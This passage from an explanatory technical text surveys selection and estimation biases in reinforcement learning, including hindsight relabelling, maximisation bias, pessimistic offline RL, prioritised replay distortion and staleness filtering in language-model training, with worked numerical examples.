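Another version applies the margin to how far the policy's preferences have changed from the original ones. Sarangi and Sinha prove that this version never does worse than the original policy, even over several decisions. But they construct a multi-decision task in which success conditioning does better than both versions for every choice of δ and λ. The value of an early action depends on how the policy will act later, so improving each decision separately may not improve the whole sequence.

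No method can improve on exact success conditioning when each complete answer is always right or always wrong, as with a mathematics problem and a reliable checker, because a model that reproduced only the correct answers would already have a success rate of 1. If including failures improves real language models on such problems, the benefit must come from the limits of their data or training, which this theory does not cover.

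Sarangi and Sinha also tested the methods on a search model that retrieves passages from a collection of 8.84 million. A separate language model scored each result between 0 and 1. Starting from a partly trained search model, success-only training raised the average score of randomly sampled results from 0.530 to 0.647, and the second version of the comparison raised it to 0.684. For the list of results the model would return in use, success-only training lowered the average score slightly, from 0.394 to 0.386, while the comparison raised it to 0.470. The pattern was the same with two better-trained starting models. The researchers used separate validation data to choose the best of 45 settings for the comparison, while success-only training had no such settings to tune.

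### Giving a failed attempt a new goal

Learning only from successful attempts is of little use if there are hardly any. Robots often have to reach one exact position out of a huge number, and receive no reward for getting close. If an attempt has a one in ten chance of being accurate enough in each of six independent dimensions, only one attempt in a million will succeed on average.

Hindsight experience replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, turns failed attempts into examples of how to reach other goals. If a robot aims for position A but reaches B, the algorithm stores the attempt. When it later trains on a step from that attempt, it usually replaces A with a position the robot reached after that step, such as B, and recalculates the reward. It uses the result to update its estimate of how useful the action is for reaching the new goal. It keeps the original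 goal in a minority of cases, typically one in five or one in nine.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, prove that choosing the goal afterwards causes no bias in a deterministic environment where every goal is reachable from every starting point. In such an environment, action a in state s always leads to the same next state, whichever goal the algorithm assigns. The choice affects which steps the algorithm learns from most, but not what follows each action.

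An earlier paper, *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018), instead argued that relabelling wrongly assumes the robot would have taken the same actions if it had been aiming for the new goal. Lanka and Wu made the rewards for relabelled steps more favourable than those for real ones, which sped up learning in two simulated robot-arm tasks. But their algorithm can learn from actions that its current policy would not choose, and physics simulations like theirs are largely deterministic. There was therefore probably little bias to remove, and the gain probably had some other cause. In a more random environment, larger rewards for relabelled successes would tend to make overestimates worse.

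### When reaching the goal was luck

To show the bias, Blier and Ollivier add one action that moves the agent to a random state and leaves it stuck there. Suppose there are 100 states, the original goals are random, and the algorithm relabels four steps in five. The action reaches a given goal 1 percent of the time. But every relabelled record counts as a success, because the new goal is wherever the agent landed, so the action appears to succeed about 80 percent of the time in the training data for any goal. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight replay overrates the action for every goal, and in their experiment the agent learned to always choose it.

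Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this survivorship bias and derive its size from Bayes' rule. In simplified notation, when the algorithm picks a goal g from the rest of the trajectory, the next state s' follows

P(s' | s, a, g) = P(s' | s, a) × P(g | s') / P(g | s, a)

P(g | s') is the probability that the algorithm will pick g if the agent is now in s', and P(g | s, a) is the same probability before the next state is known. Next states from which the agent is likely to reach g are therefore too common in the data. In deterministic environments the next state is certain, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and this bias does not arise.

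In one of their tests, a robot can take a short path across a patch that stops it 75 percent of the time, or a longer, safe path. Suppose a robot that crosses the patch always reaches its original goal, and the algorithm always uses the final position as the new goal. If a robot gets stuck, the patch becomes its new goal, so the relabelled attempts with the original goal include no failed crossings. Hindsight replay learned to take the risky path.

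Weighting alone cannot correct data that contain no failed crossings, for the same reason that it cannot correct a log of clicked items only. Schramm and colleagues therefore use a goal chosen at random, regardless of what the robot did, for a share α of the training examples. Each example then receives the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / [α P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) P(g | s')]

For the risky patch, P(g | s, a) is 0.25, and P(g | s') is 1 after a crossing and 0 after getting stuck. With α = 0.5, the weights restore the true probabilities:

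| | True probability | Relabelled goals only | Half relabelled, half random | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Robot gets stuck | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

In practice, a network has to estimate these probabilities, and large weights add noise. Schramm and colleagues therefore limited the weights and found that a narrow range of about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the example, those limits would leave the estimated chance of crossing at about 50 percent, so the best-performing version corrects only part of the bias.

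Even so, Schramm and colleagues' method did better than ordinary hindsight replay wherever chance mattered. A simulated car trained with ordinary hindsight replay ran red lights, while one trained with the new method waited. When a robot threw a ball to a target with a 50 percent chance of wind, the new method raised the success rate from 55 to 75 percent. The two methods did equally well on three nearly deterministic robot-arm tasks. The evidence from a physical robot is weak. With its short route blocked, the robot reached 6 of 10 goals with the new method and 4 of 10 with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

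The proof that the weights remove the bias assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. The throwing task breaks this assumption, because the wind lasts for the whole attempt and the robot cannot observe it. The new method underestimated its own rewards on this task, but the robot still threw more accurately with it than with ordinary hindsight replay.

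## Selection made by the learning algorithm itself

Many learning algorithms repeatedly pick the action with the highest estimated value. This is similar to an engineer deliberately keeping only successful attempts, except that no one intends the selection. Suppose an agent can choose among ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average. This overestimate is known as maximisation bias.

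### How the error spreads in Q-learning

Q-learning, one of the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms, takes such a maximum at every update. It moves its estimate for action a in state s towards the target

r + γ max_a' Q(s', a')

If the ten worthless actions are the options in the next state s' and γ is 0.9, the target is too high by 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the inflated value of s then raises the estimates for the states that lead to it. Suppose a task is a long row of states, each with ten worthless actions and fresh errors of the same size. The highest estimate averages 1.54 in the last state, 2.92 in the one before it and about 10 in the tenth from the end. Further back it approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9) = 15.4, although no action in the task earns any reward.

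*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that inaccurate estimates can cause overestimation whether the errors come from lucky rewards or another source. It found substantial overestimation in DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on some Atari video games. Those games are deterministic, so the errors presumably came from the network.

A double estimator reduces the bias by splitting the data at random into two halves, A and B. It uses A to pick an action and B to estimate that action's value. A lucky result in A doesn't make a lucky result in B more likely, so the estimate for the ten worthless actions averages 0. But when the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate the highest value, as *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains, because the action it picks using A is sometimes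 not the best one.

For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 with all the data and 1.41 with half of it. The action with the higher estimate in one half of the data is the better action 69 percent of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.69. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, which is closer to the true value of 1. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) likewise found that the accuracy of such methods depends heavily on the problem.

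Double DQN applies the idea to neural networks. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives its target as

r + γ Q(s', argmax_a Q(s', a; θ); θ⁻)

The network's current weights θ pick the action, and an older copy, θ⁻, estimates its value. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes this as only a partial remedy. The older copy probably shares many of the current network's errors. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.8, the bias in the ten-action example would fall only from 1.54 to 1.23.

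### Why a fixed log makes it worse

An online agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action, as a recommender does by showing an overrated item, but an offline agent cannot. Its log may contain very few records of some actions, and its estimates for those actions have the largest errors. If an action is missing from the log, a neural network still extrapolates a value for it, and taking the maximum over actions tends to select the values that extrapolation overestimates most.

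*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a bandit in which each reward has a normal error of standard deviation 1, so the estimate for an action with N records has standard error 1/√N. Suppose one action is worth 1 and has 100 records, while nine others are worth 0 and have one record each. The good action's estimate will be close to 1, but at least one of the others will usually have a higher estimate by luck, so an agent that picks the highest estimate chooses the good action only 21 percent of the time.

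Pessimism means subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. The table shows how often the agent chooses the good action. The penalty used is 2.8 standard errors, large enough to cover the errors in all ten actions' estimates at once with 95 percent probability.

| Rule | Good action recorded 100 times, others once | Good action recorded once, others 100 times |
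|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 21% | 80% |
| Highest estimate minus penalty | 99.8% | 5% |

Pessimism almost eliminates the mistakes when the log covers the good action well, and makes them much more common when it doesn't. It is a sensible rule for logs from competent decision-makers, who tend to take good actions often.

### Three sources of loss

Jin and colleagues split the loss from a learned policy into three parts. With a single decision, let μ be an action's true value, μ̂ its estimate, a* the best action and â the one the agent chooses. Then

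μ(a*) − μ(â) = [μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(â)]

They call the first bracket, the overestimate of the chosen action's value, "spurious correlation". It tends to be positive because the same data determine both the choice and the error, and it would average zero if the choice were independent of the errors. The second bracket, "intrinsic uncertainty", concerns only the best action, which doesn't depend on the data. The third, "optimisation error", is never positive if the agent picks the highest estimate. For ten equally worthless actions, the brackets average 1.54, 0 and −1.54, so the agent overestimates its reward but loses nothing by its choice.

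For a sequence of decisions, the first part adds up errors along the path the learned policy takes, and the second adds up errors along the best policy's path. Suppose that, with high probability, a penalty Γ is at least as large as the error for every state and action. Subtracting it makes every estimate too low, so the first part can no longer add to the loss. Jin and colleagues prove that the total loss over H steps is then at most

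2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy π* would encounter. Poor coverage of other paths no longer matters. In the example with ten actions, the limit is 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 if the good action has 100 records. With one record it is 5.6, which says nothing, since the agent can lose at most 1. For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

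This guarantee does not cover hidden confounding. Jin and colleagues assume that, given the recorded state and action, the logged rewards and next states follow the true probabilities of the task. The clinic with hidden severity violates this assumption. Treatment appears harmful in the clinic's log, and the penalty shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, so a pessimistic agent would still stop treating patients.

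### Estimating the penalty with several networks

In a large task, no simple count of records is available from which to calculate Γ. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several value networks, called critics, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Each critic i in their algorithm, SCORE, learns from the target

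r + γ Q_i(s', a') − β u(s, a)

Here u is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates and β sets the strength of the penalty. The critics give poor estimates of uncertainty early in training, so SCORE first keeps the policy close to the logged actions and then gradually relaxes this constraint.

Deng and colleagues tested SCORE on 15 datasets from three simulated robots, whose controllers ranged from random to expert. SCORE scored higher overall than eight other methods and trained about three times as fast as PBRL, one of its two closest competitors. Removing the penalty lowered performance on both datasets tested, severely on one, as value estimates jumped or exploded. Penalty strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 worked about equally well, but at 2.0 the estimates became extremely negative and the robot learned little. Without the initial constraint, the measured uncertainty swung between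 enormous values on a dataset from a single controller.

The robots' movements are deterministic, so the errors behind these results came from gaps in the data and from the networks, not from lucky outcomes. The experiments cannot show whether the critics' disagreement is ever as large as the theory requires. Critics trained on the same log can share an error, and u would not reveal it.

### Collider bias or ordinary error

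The correlation that Jin and colleagues describe fits the definition of a spurious correlation used here, because picking the action at random would remove it. The dataset is a common cause of the policy and of the errors in its estimates, so the structure is a fork. But popularity, the confounder in the catalogue example, would bias the next log in the same way, whereas the lucky results in one log would not recur in another. With 100 times as many records of each action, the bias for the ten worthless actions also falls from 1.54 to 0.15, while a larger log would not change the false effect in the catalogue example.

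The estimate can also be a collider, because it is the sum of an action's true value and luck. Suppose true values also vary between actions, with a standard deviation of 1. Value and luck are independent across all actions, but their correlation is about −0.49 for the action with the highest of ten estimates. On average, that action's estimate is 2.18, and half of this is luck.

However, this correlation does not cause the bias. When all ten actions have the same value, luck cannot correlate with value, yet the overestimate is 1.54, compared with 1.09 when the values vary. Maximisation bias is better described as ordinary estimation error followed by selection. The survey by Deng and colleagues divides spurious correlations into confounding bias and selection bias, and a correlation that disappears in a large enough sample does not obviously fit either category.

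### Why adaptive averages are too low

An agent that collects its own data can have the opposite problem. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that the average recorded reward of each option tends to be too low if the agent samples promising options more often. An option that starts with good luck gets more trials, which bring its average back towards its true value. An option that starts with bad luck, like an underrated item in a recommender, gets few further trials, so its average stays low.

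Their smallest example has two options, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent tries each once, then uses the third trial on whichever gave the higher reward, or on the first option if they tied. The table covers the case where both options give 1 half of the time, so the four combinations of first results are equally likely. The last three columns are averages over the result of the third trial.

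| First results (option 1, option 2) | Third trial | Average of option 1 | Average of option 2 | Higher of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | option 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0 | option 1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | option 2 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | option 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mean of all four | | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Both options are worth 0.5. Over many runs, each option's recorded mean averages below 0.5, but the higher of the two means in each run averages above 0.5, because the leading option varies from run to run. Estimates from a drug trial can therefore be too low on average for every option and still be too high on average for the winner.

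The general proof needs two conditions. First, if the agent would choose an option when its average is low, it must also choose it when the average is higher and all else is equal. Second, when the agent doesn't choose an option, that option's past results must not affect which of the others it picks. Common methods such as Thompson sampling and a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm meet both conditions.

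Nie and colleagues simulated agents choosing between two options with mean rewards of 1 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that always chose the option with the higher average reward so far underestimated the options' values by 0.29 after 8 trials. The bias was still 0.20 after 1,000 trials, because such an agent can permanently stop choosing an option. Agents that kept making some random choices had almost no bias in the long run.

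Removing this bias can make estimates less accurate. One method takes two samples at each trial and uses one to guide the next choice and the other only for estimation. This removes the bias but leaves half of the data out of the estimate. Compared with no correction, it made the mean squared error 1 to 35 percent larger in tests of 8 to 40 trials, but 5 to 10 percent smaller in tests of 1,000 trials. Inverse propensity weighting also removes the bias, but in the short tests it made the error 2.4 to 4 times as large. A third method calculates how likely the agent's choices were, given the results so far, and includes this in the estimate. It removed at least 82 percent of the bias and reduced the mean squared error in every test, though sometimes only slightly. It requires knowing the agent's rule and adding noise to its choices during the experiment, so it can't correct estimates from an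 existing log.

### Replaying surprising outcomes

Selection can also occur when an agent trains on its stored experience. Many agents keep past transitions (state, action, reward and next state) in a buffer and train on random draws from it. Prioritised experience replay (Schaul et al., 2016) draws a transition more often if the agent's prediction for it was far off. The probability of drawing a transition is proportional to |δ|^α, where δ is the prediction error and α sets how strongly the method favours large errors.

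A large error can mean that the agent has something to learn, or merely that something unlikely happened. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, separate two effects of the priorities. They affect how often the agent revisits each combination of state and action, which is their purpose. They also affect which outcomes of that combination the agent sees again, which distorts its picture of how likely each outcome is. The paper measures this distortion for each combination g by

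D_g = ½ Σ_o |q_g(o) − f_g(o)|

where f_g(o) is outcome o's share of the stored transitions in g and q_g(o) is its share of the draws. D is 0 if the two distributions agree and 1 if they do not overlap.

In the simplest test, a safe action always pays 2, while a gamble pays 100 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 1. If the agent correctly estimates the gamble's value at 1, its error is 99 for a win and 1 for a loss. With α = 0.6, each stored win is drawn 99^0.6, or about 16, times as often as each stored loss. Wins then make up 14 percent of the draws instead of 1 percent, so the estimate rises above 1.

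The usual correction multiplies each update by (1/P)^β, where P is the transition's probability of being drawn. With β = 1 this is inverse propensity weighting, but many systems start with a lower β and raise it during training. The estimate stops rising when the weighted errors balance, which happens when

Q/(100 − Q) = 99^(−1/(1 + α(1 − β)))

This formula assumes that exactly 1 percent of the stored gambles are wins and that the priorities are up to date. The table compares its results for α = 0.6 with the average reward in Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's experiment, where β was fixed. The last column is for a corrected method, described below.

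| β | Calculated estimate for the gamble | Reward, prioritised replay | Reward, corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.02 | 1.97 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.98 | 1.97 |

The agent gambles when it estimates the gamble's value at more than 2, the value of the safe action, and the measured rewards change at about the point the calculation predicts. For β = 0.4, the same calculation gives a distortion D of 0.061, and Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof measured 0.062. A larger buffer would not reduce the distortion, because the preference for wins depends on the size of the errors, not the number of records.

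The corrected method, SAMPLE, uses the priorities only to choose a state-action pair, then draws uniformly from the stored transitions for that pair. This makes D exactly 0. One variant averages the targets of those transitions, and another draws from a table of outcome counts. Full weighting with β = 1 worked just as well in the gambling test, since the selection probabilities are known and positive. But, at least on average, it also cancels the extra emphasis on useful situations that SAMPLE is meant to preserve.

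The distortion can also make an agent too cautious. In a grid of slippery ice, where the reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −300 for falling into a hole, prioritised replay sampled the rare falls too often. Late in training, with β rising as usual, the agent reached the goal in 62 percent of trials, compared with 87 percent for SAMPLE and 86 percent for uniform replay. With fixed settings, results on the ice varied so much between runs that SAMPLE's advantage over prioritised replay was often uncertain.

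The last test used five simplified Atari games. Screens seldom repeat exactly, so the researchers trained a separate network to group similar ones. They made rewards noisier without changing their average by subtracting 30 from 2 percent of positive rewards and adding 0.61 to the rest. The table shows average scores over training, measured in the games without this noise.

| | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | SAMPLE |
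|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

SAMPLE repaired most of the damage in four games, but it was not clearly better than uniform replay in any of them and was worse in Freeway. The evidence for the distortion is therefore stronger than the evidence that prioritising with this correction is worthwhile. The researchers chose each method's learning rate using the games without noise, so prioritised replay might have done better with a rate chosen for the noisy ones.

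### Discarding stale answers

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often have some machines generate answers while others update the model. This saves time, but the version of the model that wrote an answer may be several updates old by the time the answer is used for training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this staleness into updates that occur while the model is writing the answer and updates that occur while the finished answer waits in a queue. When the queue grows too long, the system can discard the stalest answers.

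Hard problems often need longer answers, which take more time to write and so become staler. A filter based only on age may remove answers to hard problems more often than answers to easy ones. Suppose half of 1,000 answers concern hard problems, and the filter removes 45 percent of those but only 15 percent of the others. Answers to hard problems would then make up 39 percent of the training data instead of 50 percent.

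Li and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for this. Late in training, a model trained with the age filter earned higher rewards on its training problems than one trained without any overlap between writing and updating, as it would if its problems had become easier. In a separate test with a fixed model, problems the model answered less accurately tended to have staler answers.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Higher training rewards could have other causes, and the second test shows which problems a filter would probably discard, not which ones it discarded in the main experiment. Comparing the difficulty of the discarded and retained problems would be a more direct check.

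Any harm was also smaller than the benefit of fresher data. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics problems, at each method's best point in training. PACE, Li and colleagues' method, counts waiting time in full but discounts the age added during writing if the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written.

| | Answers in one turn | Several turns with a code tool |
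|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Overlap, no filter | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Overlap, filter by age | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| Overlap, PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

PACE beat the age filter by about 2 points in both settings. Keeping more hard problems may explain this, or PACE may have been better at choosing answers that were still useful for training. The system accepts or rejects all the answers to a problem together, so the filter mainly changes the mix of problems and should not make a wrong answer to any one problem look right.

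### Answers that were already likely

Some papers use "selection bias" for a different effect of reinforcement learning on language models. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use it to mean that training is more likely to reinforce a correct answer if the model already gave that answer often. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the model writes with probabilities 0.10 and 0.001. A solution can earn a reward only if it appears, and in 16 attempts the first has an 81 percent chance of appearing at least once, while the second has a 1.6 percent chance.

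The imbalance remains even if training finds and rewards both solutions. In the standard setup, which penalises the new model for moving away from the old one, training multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. If the factor is 4, the two probabilities rise from 0.10 and 0.001 to 0.40 and 0.004, so the common solution gains a hundred times as much probability. Gai and colleagues call this second effect "reinforcement bias".

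Both solutions are correct and every reward is accurate, so neither effect involves a false correlation. But the model's solutions become less varied, which lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts will solve a hard problem. Gai and colleagues therefore change the reward instead of reweighting the data. They give a correct answer a larger reward the less likely it was under the original model. In their tests, this improved both single-attempt and many-attempt accuracy, by up to 6.7 percent on one set of competition problems.
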